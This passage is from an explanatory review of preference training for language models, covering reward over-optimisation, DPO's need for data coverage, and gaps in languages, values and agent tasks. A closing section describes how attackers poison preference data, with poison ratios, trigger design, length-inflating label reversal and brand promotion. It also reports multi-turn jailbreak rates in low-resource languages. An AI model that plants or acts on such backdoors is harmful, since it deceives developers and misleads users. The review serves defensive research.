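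Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses moving outside the reward model's training distribution. This is reasonable, but they didn't measure coverage directly. Their set-up also excludes all faults in human judgement, because the gold reward is correct by definition.

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for rewards based on written criteria. In one medical experiment, the score on the training criteria rose to 72%, while the score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

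The decline isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks responses correctly, so best-of-N against it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects. In a reinforcement-learning run on HH-RLHF, He and colleagues found that the learned reward and the win rate against the starting model rose together throughout. They note that the reward model could still be faulty, since its errors may limit the improvement without reversing it.

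How far a developer can usefully optimise depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which every response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparisons then reveal nothing about responses outside them. The expected reward of an unseen response stays at the average, and a policy gains nothing by choosing it. They prove that the gain over the starting model is at most

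$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* reaches roughly log(*pM*), going further from the start brings little except the risk of over-optimisation. Extra data raise the ceiling slowly. Even if *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts it by only about 37%.

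Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and much smaller reward models in training. The best achievable gold reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, though log *M* fitted almost as well.

Developers can also collect judgements on the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance into *n* rounds of retraining adds *b d* log *n* to the gold reward, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

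### Why DPO needs broader data

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while methods that sample fresh responses during training can do so with local coverage. Their proof uses three responses, A, B and C, and the starting model never produces C. If DPO slightly underestimates the rewards of A and B, by 0.05 each, and β is 0.1, each receives e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 39% goes to C. The policy looks accurate on the kinds of response in the data, but its KL divergence from the starting model is infinite.

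Reinforcement learning avoids this because it applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy has just produced, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts to produce C. If the reward model's scores stay between −*R* and *R*, the divergence of the optimal policy can't exceed 2*R*/β. DPO's loss, by contrast, restrains the policy only on recorded responses. Even with fresh sampling, though, the reward model's score for C is still a guess at how good C is.

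The theorem shows that a bad policy can satisfy DPO's accuracy condition, but training may not find one. In a practical test, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses to ordinary DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence from the starting model fell from about 69 to 49. This hybrid still did worse than full reinforcement learning, so the penalty doesn't account for all of the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning.

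The HH-RLHF experiment by He and colleagues supports part of this argument. As DPO moved the policy further from the starting model, accuracy on held-out comparisons kept improving, but the win rate of the policy's responses peaked and then declined. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have kept training. Close to the starting model, however, DPO achieved a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. Broad coverage therefore seems to matter most when training changes the model a lot.

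Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worry about the opposite problem, that a good response missing from the data can't gain probability. They present a theorem that a DPO step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. This can't be strictly true of a neural network, where an update made for one response alters the weights that produce all the others. But nothing in the loss directly raises the missing response's probability. In their experiments, improving the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. A dataset with no good answers to some kind of prompt is therefore a poor basis for DPO, even if the responses in each pair clearly differ in quality.

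Collecting new judgements as the policy changes helps more than collecting them all at the start. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of DPO in which an annotator judges new pairs sampled from the current policy in each round. Each round brings the policy closer to the target, so the next round's responses cover the target better. In the worst case, a fixed dataset needs about κ/ε² comparisons to reduce the error to ε. Repeated rounds need about κ log(1/ε), plus a term that doesn't depend on coverage. Both need roughly κ comparisons before they learn much. The proof assumes that the annotator's choices reflect the true preferences. If the annotator is biased, the policy would converge on the annotator's preferences instead.

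### When candidate responses are too alike

A large dataset with varied annotators can still have poor coverage if the responses they choose between are too similar. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, an annotator who wanted a religious one can still choose the best of them, but the dataset won't record that preference.

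Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, examined how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared three responses by hand, two expressing opposite values and one balancing them. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer.

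Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions on which values differ around the world. One runs from secular-rational to traditional, and the other from self-expression to survival, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security. In every country, people's average choices covered all four combinations. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of the human scores. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

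The contrast between people and models is probably somewhat exaggerated. People chose from responses that the researchers had deliberately made different, while the models wrote what they normally would. The main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred the default Llama answer. Each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven choices, so part of the variation among people is due to chance.

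The evidence about the candidate responses is stronger because it doesn't depend on the survey. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. More random sampling didn't reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses together that represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose to 53%.

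Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They built three datasets from PRISM's prompts, one with ordinary responses from a single model, one with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated responses from a single model. GPT-4o labelled each pair of responses according to a target value, such as "traditional", and the researchers trained Llama models on the labelled pairs. With either set of ordinary responses, the trained models beat the original models on the target value only slightly more often than chance. With the negatively correlated responses, they won about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o also scored the trained models' answers, the experiment shows that the models learned each value as GPT-4o judged it, but doesn't show whether people would like the answers.

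The team used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default Llama answer. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study disagreement about the same responses. By contrast, HH-RLHF has 115 annotators and one judgement per prompt.

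Asking a model for diverse values may lead it to add a value where it doesn't belong, which may be why annotators in this dataset penalised talk of sustainability. The method also increases variation only in the ways that the developer requests or the model supplies unprompted.

### Whether models generalise across the gaps

At least to some extent, reward models learn features that responses share, so one comparison can help determine the score of a response that nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues tested their reward models on 128 prompts that were absent from training, and the models still picked better responses. Their theory treats responses as independent, but the experiment worked only because responses share features.

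A reward model can extrapolate correctly to an answer that annotators never compared, as in this example adapted from Song and colleagues. Suppose a user makes two factual mistakes, and three possible answers correct neither, one or both. Annotators have compared only the first two, and the reward model has learned that correcting a mistake adds 4.5 to the score. If it scores answers by the number of corrections, it will score the third another 4.5 higher. If the language model starts out giving each answer equally often, training with β at 1 makes it give the unseen answer, which is the best one, 99% of the time, and both of the others less often than before.

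In simulations, Song and colleagues found that both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response when it was missing from the data, provided that responses shared features. Without shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but sometimes favoured poor ones over the best.

Kim and colleagues use a definition of coverage that allows for shared features. It compares how much the features vary among responses to the same prompt, under the policy and in the data:

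$$\mathbb{V}_{\pi} \preceq \kappa\,\mathbb{V}_{\mu}$$

Here 𝕍 is the covariance matrix of the features, and the condition means that no combination of features varies more than κ times as much under the policy as in the data. In the example with two mistakes, κ is infinite under the response-level definition because the third answer is missing from the data. Under this definition, κ is never more than 4 if the two recorded answers are equally common.

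Generalisation therefore requires recorded pairs whose two responses differ in the relevant feature. Few pairs of ordinary PRISM responses differed much in the target value, so training on them hardly changed the models' behaviour. This happened even though Llama could write traditional answers when the researchers asked for a range of values, and the judge labelled every pair with the target value in mind.

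The relation between the feature and quality must also hold outside the preference data. The same reasoning fails when the feature is length instead of the number of corrections. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that learns from short answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. A larger model may be less prone to this, but neither its size nor its accuracy on held-back pairs can show that a relation learned in one situation holds in another.

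## Which languages, values and situations the data leave out

A reward model can judge unseen cases only by features that differed between the paired responses in its training data. How often it faces such cases depends on what the datasets contain. Researchers have audited several public datasets by language, value and kind of task, but they cannot access the private data behind the leading models.

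### Languages

Zhang and colleagues describe existing preference datasets as almost exclusively English. Djuhera and colleagues labelled the language of every prompt in their five datasets and found that four were 96–99% English. In the fifth, TuluDPO, about 12% of prompts were in other languages, mainly French and German.

Arabic has more than 400 million native speakers, but most of its public training data cover only a few tasks. *A Review of Arabic Post-Training Datasets and Their Limitations* (Alkhowaiter, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 366 datasets from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, into 12 kinds of task. Translation made up 42.3% of them, question answering 38.3% and summarisation 12.3%. At most three datasets (under 1%) dealt with cultural alignment, and eight dealt with robustness and safety. None covered code generation or function calling, which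 lets a model operate software tools.

The review counts a dataset of a few hundred rows the same as one of a million and leaves another 341 Arabic datasets uncategorised, so some gaps may be smaller than they look. But it includes every kind of post-training data, so Arabic preference data must be even scarcer. Developers of Arabic models have often made up for the shortage by translating English datasets. AceGPT's developers also prompted GPT-4 in Arabic, which produced more culturally nuanced answers than English prompts did.

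Translation can make coverage look better than it is. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 20 datasets that include Hausa, Swahili or French. They assessed each language within each dataset separately, making 25 assessments in all. They looked for six kinds of gap:

- text that is less native than its description implies
- missing or low agreement between annotators
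- restricted access
- missing categories of harm
- the same text reused in several datasets
- measured differences in quality between languages that went through the same process

The audit's clearest result is about kinds of harm. Here, "native" means people wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means translators adjusted it to the culture.

| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
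| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

Onuoha and colleagues would fill the gaps in self-harm and sexual content first, because people often speak of these things indirectly and a translated English prompt won't contain the local euphemisms. Coverage in the table doesn't depend only on how well resourced a language is. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected tweets about an election, while French has none.

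Other gaps can be found only by opening the files. In one dataset, Hausa and Swahili went through the same translation process, with a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but the developers released both. Another dataset was described as having 986 Hausa prompts, but its release contains 300. A Swahili collection of 101,014 items combines three older collections, two of which the audit had already counted separately.

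The audited datasets contain labelled posts, test prompts and sample conversations rather than comparisons between responses. The audit therefore shows what material a developer could start from, but not what any company trained on. Only one person graded each language in each dataset, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

### Values

Counting values is harder, because someone has to decide which value an item expresses. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories from the literature on philosophy and ethics, and five researchers sorted 6,501 items from HH-RLHF into them by hand. Information seeking was the most common with 2,403 items, followed by wisdom and knowledge with 1,999. Empathy and helpfulness had 396, well-being and peace 386, and justice and rights 203, or 3.1% of the total.

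The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three full datasets. Justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of HH-RLHF, 0.17% of a set of GPT-4 answers to instructions, and 0.04% (about eight items) of OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons.

The audit is better evidence about which subjects are rare than about which values annotators preferred, because its categories mainly describe what users asked about. The researchers filed a question about where to get a flu vaccination under information seeking, and one about losing ten pounds under well-being. The classifier found almost the same mix in chosen and rejected responses. For example, it assigned 33.84% of chosen responses and 33.71% of rejected ones to the category "wisdom and knowledge". It may often have missed the part that differed, because it read at most 128 tokens of each item and the two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation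 are identical until the final reply.

Preference training depends more on how many pairs contain one response that follows a value and one that doesn't. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues searched six public datasets for such pairs, including HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Community Alignment. They began with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and wanted 4,000 pairs for each, without using any pair for more than one value. They found enough for 49 values and dropped the other 17, about a quarter of the list.

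A value with fewer than 4,000 pairs is not necessarily absent from the data, especially when values compete for the same pairs. But the list may also understate the problem, because Liu and colleagues kept only values they could test in a single episode. This excludes values that show only over a long relationship with a user, such as not encouraging dependence.

Even on a contested subject, the two responses in a preference pair may express the same values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF as supportive, opposed or neutral on topics such as immigration and abortion. The chosen and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

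Bhatia and colleagues also tracked how models answered 550 questions on 11 such topics during training. Supervised fine-tuning quickly set the models' stances. Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. The researchers describe the later effect of preference training as minimal, which is fair for most of their results. But in one set of runs on UltraFeedback, the share of answers supporting action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO.

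To find out whether the data or the algorithms explained this stability, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs, each with one supporting and one opposing response. DPO now strongly reinforced a stance the model already leaned towards, and moved the model partway towards a stance it didn't lean towards. PPO still changed almost nothing unless the researchers weakened the KL penalty. A lack of contrast in the data therefore explains part of the stability, and the training method explains the rest.

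### Tasks and long conversations

Requests for information make up 38–51% of each of the four general-purpose datasets that Djuhera and colleagues labelled. None of their 12 task categories is for operating software tools, and the category for everything else holds at most 1.5% of any dataset. Some tool use may be labelled as coding or planning, but it's impossible to tell how much from the labels.

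Multi-turn conversations are common in HH-RLHF but rare in some newer data. They make up about 4% of the pairs for OLMo 3's DPO stage, for example. For Hausa and Swahili, Onuoha and colleagues found multi-turn safety conversations in only one dataset, a machine translation of conversations written by a language model.

### What training on general preferences leaves unimproved

These audits show what is missing, but not whether it matters. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, then applied either PPO or DPO, and tested five kinds of behaviour before and after:

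| Behaviour | What the test measured | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a provocative opening | No clear change |
| Stereotypes | How often the model agreed with 1,152 biased statements | From under 40% to over 80% |
| Ethics | How often it failed to recognise a wrong act, out of 983 | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% lower on average |
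| Privacy | How often it revealed details the user had asked it to keep private, in 1,800 prompts | 12% higher on average |

Training on HH-RLHF improved models' ethics but not most of their other behaviour. This looks like a coverage problem, since the dataset focuses on helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues favour a similar explanation and compare the problem to testing a model outside its training domain.

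But the ethics and stereotype results could both come from models becoming more likely to say yes. Every statement in the stereotype test was biased, so "yes" was always the wrong answer. The ethics test asked whether acts were against human morality, and all of them were, so "yes" was always right. A model that had only become more agreeable would do worse on the first test and better on the second. The tests included no harmless statements or acceptable acts, which would have exposed this. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the stereotype result to sycophancy and the privacy result to a greater tendency to comply with recent requests.

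Some of the faults also come from the labels in the data rather than from missing ones. When a user in HH-RLHF asked whether blonde people are really dumb, the annotator chose an answer that began by calling some stereotypes well-founded. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The comparisons therefore discouraged toxicity, but the fine-tuning stage taught the model to imitate the chosen responses, some of which were still toxic. Fine-tuning also caused most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping, while the privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO.

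The experiment shows that general preference data don't reliably improve behaviour they weren't selected to improve. It can't show how much of the harm came from gaps in the data, because the researchers didn't add the missing comparisons and retrain the models. The models are also small and old. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger ones but didn't test any.

### Safety in other languages and over several turns

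Models have refused harmful requests less reliably in languages with little safety data. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which refusals fell from about 90% in English to about 40% in Hausa, though the test had only 14 prompts per language. They also cite Deng and colleagues, who found that about 83% of a 2023 model's responses to harmful Swahili prompts were unsafe.

When Marx and Dunaiski repeated this kind of test in 2026, single translated prompts had mostly stopped working on commercial models. Attacks spread over several turns still produced harmful responses about 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues argue that developers fixed the weakness that was easy to measure but not the one for which good native data are scarcest.

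This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it, because they include no English rate for comparison and attacks over several turns may work in English too. Marx and Dunaiski found that translation quality explained most of the remaining differences between languages, but they measured the translation of the test prompts, not the training data. The improvement on single prompts also came while public data for these languages remained scarce, so either developers must have used private data or safety training in other languages must have carried over.

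AI judges may not be able to fill the gaps, because they can lack the same knowledge. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared language models' internal activations for chosen and rejected responses. On standard preference datasets, the average activations for the two kinds of response were up to 40% further apart after alignment training. On PRISM, whose participants come from many countries, the activations were clearly separated in pretrained models, but less so or not at all in the aligned versions.

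Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that aligned models are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. But their evidence on the PRISM dataset comes from activations, and they don't report how accurately the aligned models judge its response pairs. In a separate test on a multilingual dataset, simple classifiers applied to the activations identified the preferred response 65–69% of the time across seven languages, including German, Chinese and Russian.

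### Why language and safety labels did not predict performance

Djuhera and colleagues ignored language and safety labels when selecting data because their earlier study found that neither correlated significantly with performance after training. That finding seems to make gaps in coverage unimportant, but the study examined data for supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs.

A correlation would have been hard to find in the preference datasets anyway because the labels hardly varied. Safety classifiers rated 95–98% of the items as safe, and nearly all the items were in English. A model may also learn little about safety from a dataset with a high safety rating, because a dataset with almost no dangerous requests has few comparisons that show how to respond to one.

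The 14 benchmarks would probably have missed the effect too. They cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, following instructions, mathematics and code, all in English. The closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. None contains a harmful request to refuse, a long conversation or a tool the model could misuse. The result suggests that a developer could vary the small share of non-English or unsafe material without much effect on general ability. But a developer who selects data by these scores alone has no reason to keep the few pairs that cover rare languages or dangerous requests.

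### From chat to agent work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with software tools. A chat model may have learned to refuse when a user asks for a forged invoice, but that doesn't determine what it should do if it finds one while working as an agent that sorts a company's email. In that case nobody has asked for anything improper, and the model could ignore the invoice, report it or delete it.

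Anthropic's preference training for Claude 4 covered only chat, which was not enough for agent work. Public data would not have supplied the missing cases in every language either. For example, there are no Arabic datasets for function calling.

Safety tests for agents exist in some less-covered languages. Onuoha and colleagues describe an international exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute contributed tests in Swahili of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. These tests don't cover hate speech, self-harm or the other harms in the audit, so passing them would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in chat. Swahili was also one of three languages in which AI judges differed most from human judges, which makes automatic scoring of such tests less reliable.

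### Training on reasons instead of test cases

The most direct way to close a gap is to add examples of the missing situation. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) compared this with less direct methods on older Claude models. One test placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar cases improved the model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

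Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. This is surprising because the user faced the dilemma in the training examples, while the model faced it in the test. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. One possible explanation is that a model can learn from reasons what different situations have in common, while examples close to the test can teach it to recognise the test. The advice data covered the feature that mattered in the test, even though the situations looked different.

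Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the other effects of such training are hard to predict. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how this affected behaviour on all 66 values in their list, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted. The similarity between two values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with how far training on one carried over to the other. A measure based on the model's activations while it applied the values correlated at 0.45. A developer therefore can't tell from the wording of a principle which related gaps training on it will fill.

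The same measure helped predict how well a model would keep to its trained values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on different sets of six values, then inserted text that violated those values into the models' conversations. Models whose values had more similar activations were more likely to return to those values afterward, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' descriptions did not significantly predict this.

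Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, since training on reasons can generalize further than training on test cases and still not carry over to many of the situations in which a model will be used.

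## How malicious contributors poison preference data

If a preference dataset contains no comparisons of a certain kind, whoever adds the first ones largely decides what the model learns from them. This lets developers fill gaps, but it also lets attackers plant behaviour they want. How much an attacker can do depends on which parts of the data they control.

### What attackers control and what they want

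| What the attacker controls | Who might have this control | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | An annotator who ranks responses supplied by the developer | Reverse judgements |
| Labels and prompts | An annotator who also writes the prompts | Reverse judgements on prompts that contain a chosen signal |
| Response text | Someone who contributes pairs to a public dataset | Insert pairs in which the better response promotes a product |
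| The training platform | Whoever writes or runs the training software | Change any record after the developer has checked the data |

When a model takes images as well as text, attackers can also tamper with the images. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack that leaves every preference label correct and alters the images in a small number of pairs, too slightly for people to notice. Ordinary users can also attack a chatbot through their ratings. An attacker may target more than one stage of training, as in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

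Some attackers want to make a model worse in general, for example more harmful or long-winded. Others want it to praise a brand or attack a political cause. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen signal, known as the trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because the model behaves normally on all other prompts.

### Why a small share can be enough

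Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, each with a safe and a harmful response, and annotators preferred the safe one in 70% of them. An attacker who reverses 300 of those 70,000 choices alters 0.3% of the data and has almost no effect, because the safe response is still preferred in 69.7% of pairs. The attacker would have to reverse 20,000 choices to make safe and harmful responses equally preferred.

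Now suppose the attacker also adds an unusual word to the prompts of the 300 altered pairs. They are still 0.3% of the data, but they are all of the evidence about how to respond when that word appears. A simple reward model shows the effect:

$$r(x,y) = -a\,h(y) + b\,t(x)\,h(y)$$

Here *h*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the prompt contains the word and 0 otherwise. The safe response's score minus the harmful response's score is *a* without the word and *a* − *b* with it. Because *t*(*x*) is zero in the 99,700 clean pairs, *b* does not affect their loss, and they determine only *a*, which is about 0.85. The 300 altered pairs alone determine *b*, and their loss keeps falling as *b* grows. The reward model can therefore learn to reverse its ranking when the word appears without losing accuracy on other prompts.

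This advantage shrinks if the word is common. If the word already appears in 3,000 genuine pairs and the safe response wins 70% of them, adding 300 poisoned pairs only lowers that rate to 64%. The attacker would need 1,200 to bring it to 50%. A real reward model doesn't separate features this neatly, so only experiments can show how many poisoned pairs an attack needs.

### Corrupting the reward model and corrupting the policy

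Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and then marks the more harmful response as better. The attacker wants a trigger that unlocks harmful answers to any request. To simulate this, the researchers took the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, about 42,500 pairs, added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 and measured how often these scored the response preferred by the original annotator higher. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

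| Poison ratio (share of pairs altered) | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Altering 0.5% of the pairs, or 212 in total, was enough to make the reward model rank the wrong response above the right one more often than not when the trigger was present. At 5%, the reversal was nearly complete, since a model with 73% accuracy would score 27% if it reversed all its rankings. Accuracy without the trigger never fell, so a developer who tested only on clean data would not have noticed the poisoning.

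The final policy was much harder to corrupt. The researchers trained language models with PPO against the poisoned reward models, then compared their answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored how harmful the answers were. The backdoor appeared only once the attacker had altered about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100, and it was stronger at 10%. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were equally vulnerable.

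The attacker's influence weakens at this stage because the policy generates its own responses and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning can reward a harmful answer only if the policy produces one when the trigger is present. If the starting model answers one harmful prompt in ten harmfully, a single training pass produces about 21 such answers to reinforce at a poison ratio of 0.5%, and about 210 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr also note that more poisoned data makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings. They suspect that RLHF resists small attacks partly because it must tolerate ordinary disagreement between annotators, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

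The 5% threshold depends on the training set-up. At 3%, the attack produced a weaker backdoor when PPO ran for a second pass or when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic, although the single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics. The attack also requires the developer to reuse the annotators' prompts during reinforcement learning, because otherwise the trigger would never appear in the policy's training.

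When the attack succeeded, the trigger worked even on requests and topics that were not in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not have this effect, so reinforcement learning, which had blocked small attacks, also allowed a larger one to generalize.

### Reversing labels to make answers longer

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the annotator could edit prompts. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (also 2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues assumed an annotator who can only rank responses. Their attack, RankPoison, is designed to make a model's answers longer, which costs users more because companies often charge by length. It reverses the labels on pairs that will train the reward model to score longer answers higher, with little damage to its ability to judge safety.

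The researchers used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO. They compared RankPoison with reversing labels at random among pairs in which the shorter response had won:

| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | – | 7.4% |
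| 5% reversed at random | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% reversed by RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The poisoned reward model scored the longer response higher 50.2% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 41.5% for the clean model. Even so, the policy's answers became 36% longer. This is another case in which training turns a small change in the reward into a larger change in behaviour.

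The attack failed at a poison ratio of 1%, and the lowest ratio at which it worked was 3%. Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor triggered by a common way of opening a question. The backdoored model gave longer answers than the clean model on 70.2% of prompts with the trigger, but also on 54.4% of prompts without it, so the backdoor also affected ordinary use.

The researchers describe an attacker who controls only labels as more realistic. But RankPoison needs the whole dataset to search for suitable pairs and a clean reward model to judge them, and a hired annotator would normally have neither. The random version needs less, and it damaged safety more but lengthened answers less.

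### Promoting and attacking brands

Many developers train on public preference datasets, which gives outsiders a chance to contribute whole pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who uses this chance to make a model mention a company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably. The attack has no trigger, because the attacker wants every user to see the message.

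The researchers chose six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and had Google's PaLM 2 write responses that mentioned them but otherwise resembled the originals. They added 3,500 pairs to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of 349,000 pairs based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, for poison ratios of 1% and 4.6%. They then trained a reward model on each poisoned dataset. In each of three rounds, they sampled 32 responses to each prompt from an 11-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on the ones the reward model scored highest.

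The poisoned reward models scored a response with the planted message higher than the dataset's original chosen response 80–95% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and sentiment. Clean reward models did so 14–67% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change.

The team counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target with the intended sentiment rose over the rounds and reached at least 10% of test prompts. By this standard, 18 of the 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. With praise, all six targets on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP appeared in at least 95% of answers. Rates this high would not suit a real advertiser, because a chatbot that praised a soft drink in every answer would soon attract attention.

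The attacker needed more than the 1% poison ratio on SHP suggests. The developer in this experiment also fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred responses before the first round, and 5.1% of that fine-tuning data was planted. The fine-tuning matters because selection can amplify only what the model already produces. If one answer in a thousand mentions the brand, a batch of 32 samples contains a mention 3% of the time. If 5.3% of answers mention it, the level above which every attack succeeded, a batch contains a mention more than 80% of the time.

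Both stages mattered. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank the early poisoned models' responses, few of the top-ranked responses mentioned the target, even though the models had produced some that did.

### Choosing which pairs to poison

These attacks all went through a separate reward model, which DPO does not use. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first released in 2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tried Rando and Tramèr's attack on DPO, using the same harmlessness data and three models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. When they chose pairs at random, they had to poison about 4–5% of the data for the attack to work, much the same as with PPO.

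They then picked the pairs that had the most influence on DPO's training, and reported a similar effect with only 0.5%, again 212 pairs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to 200 prompts from 1 to 5:

| Passes through the data | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, chosen | 4%, random | 4%, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 4.18 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

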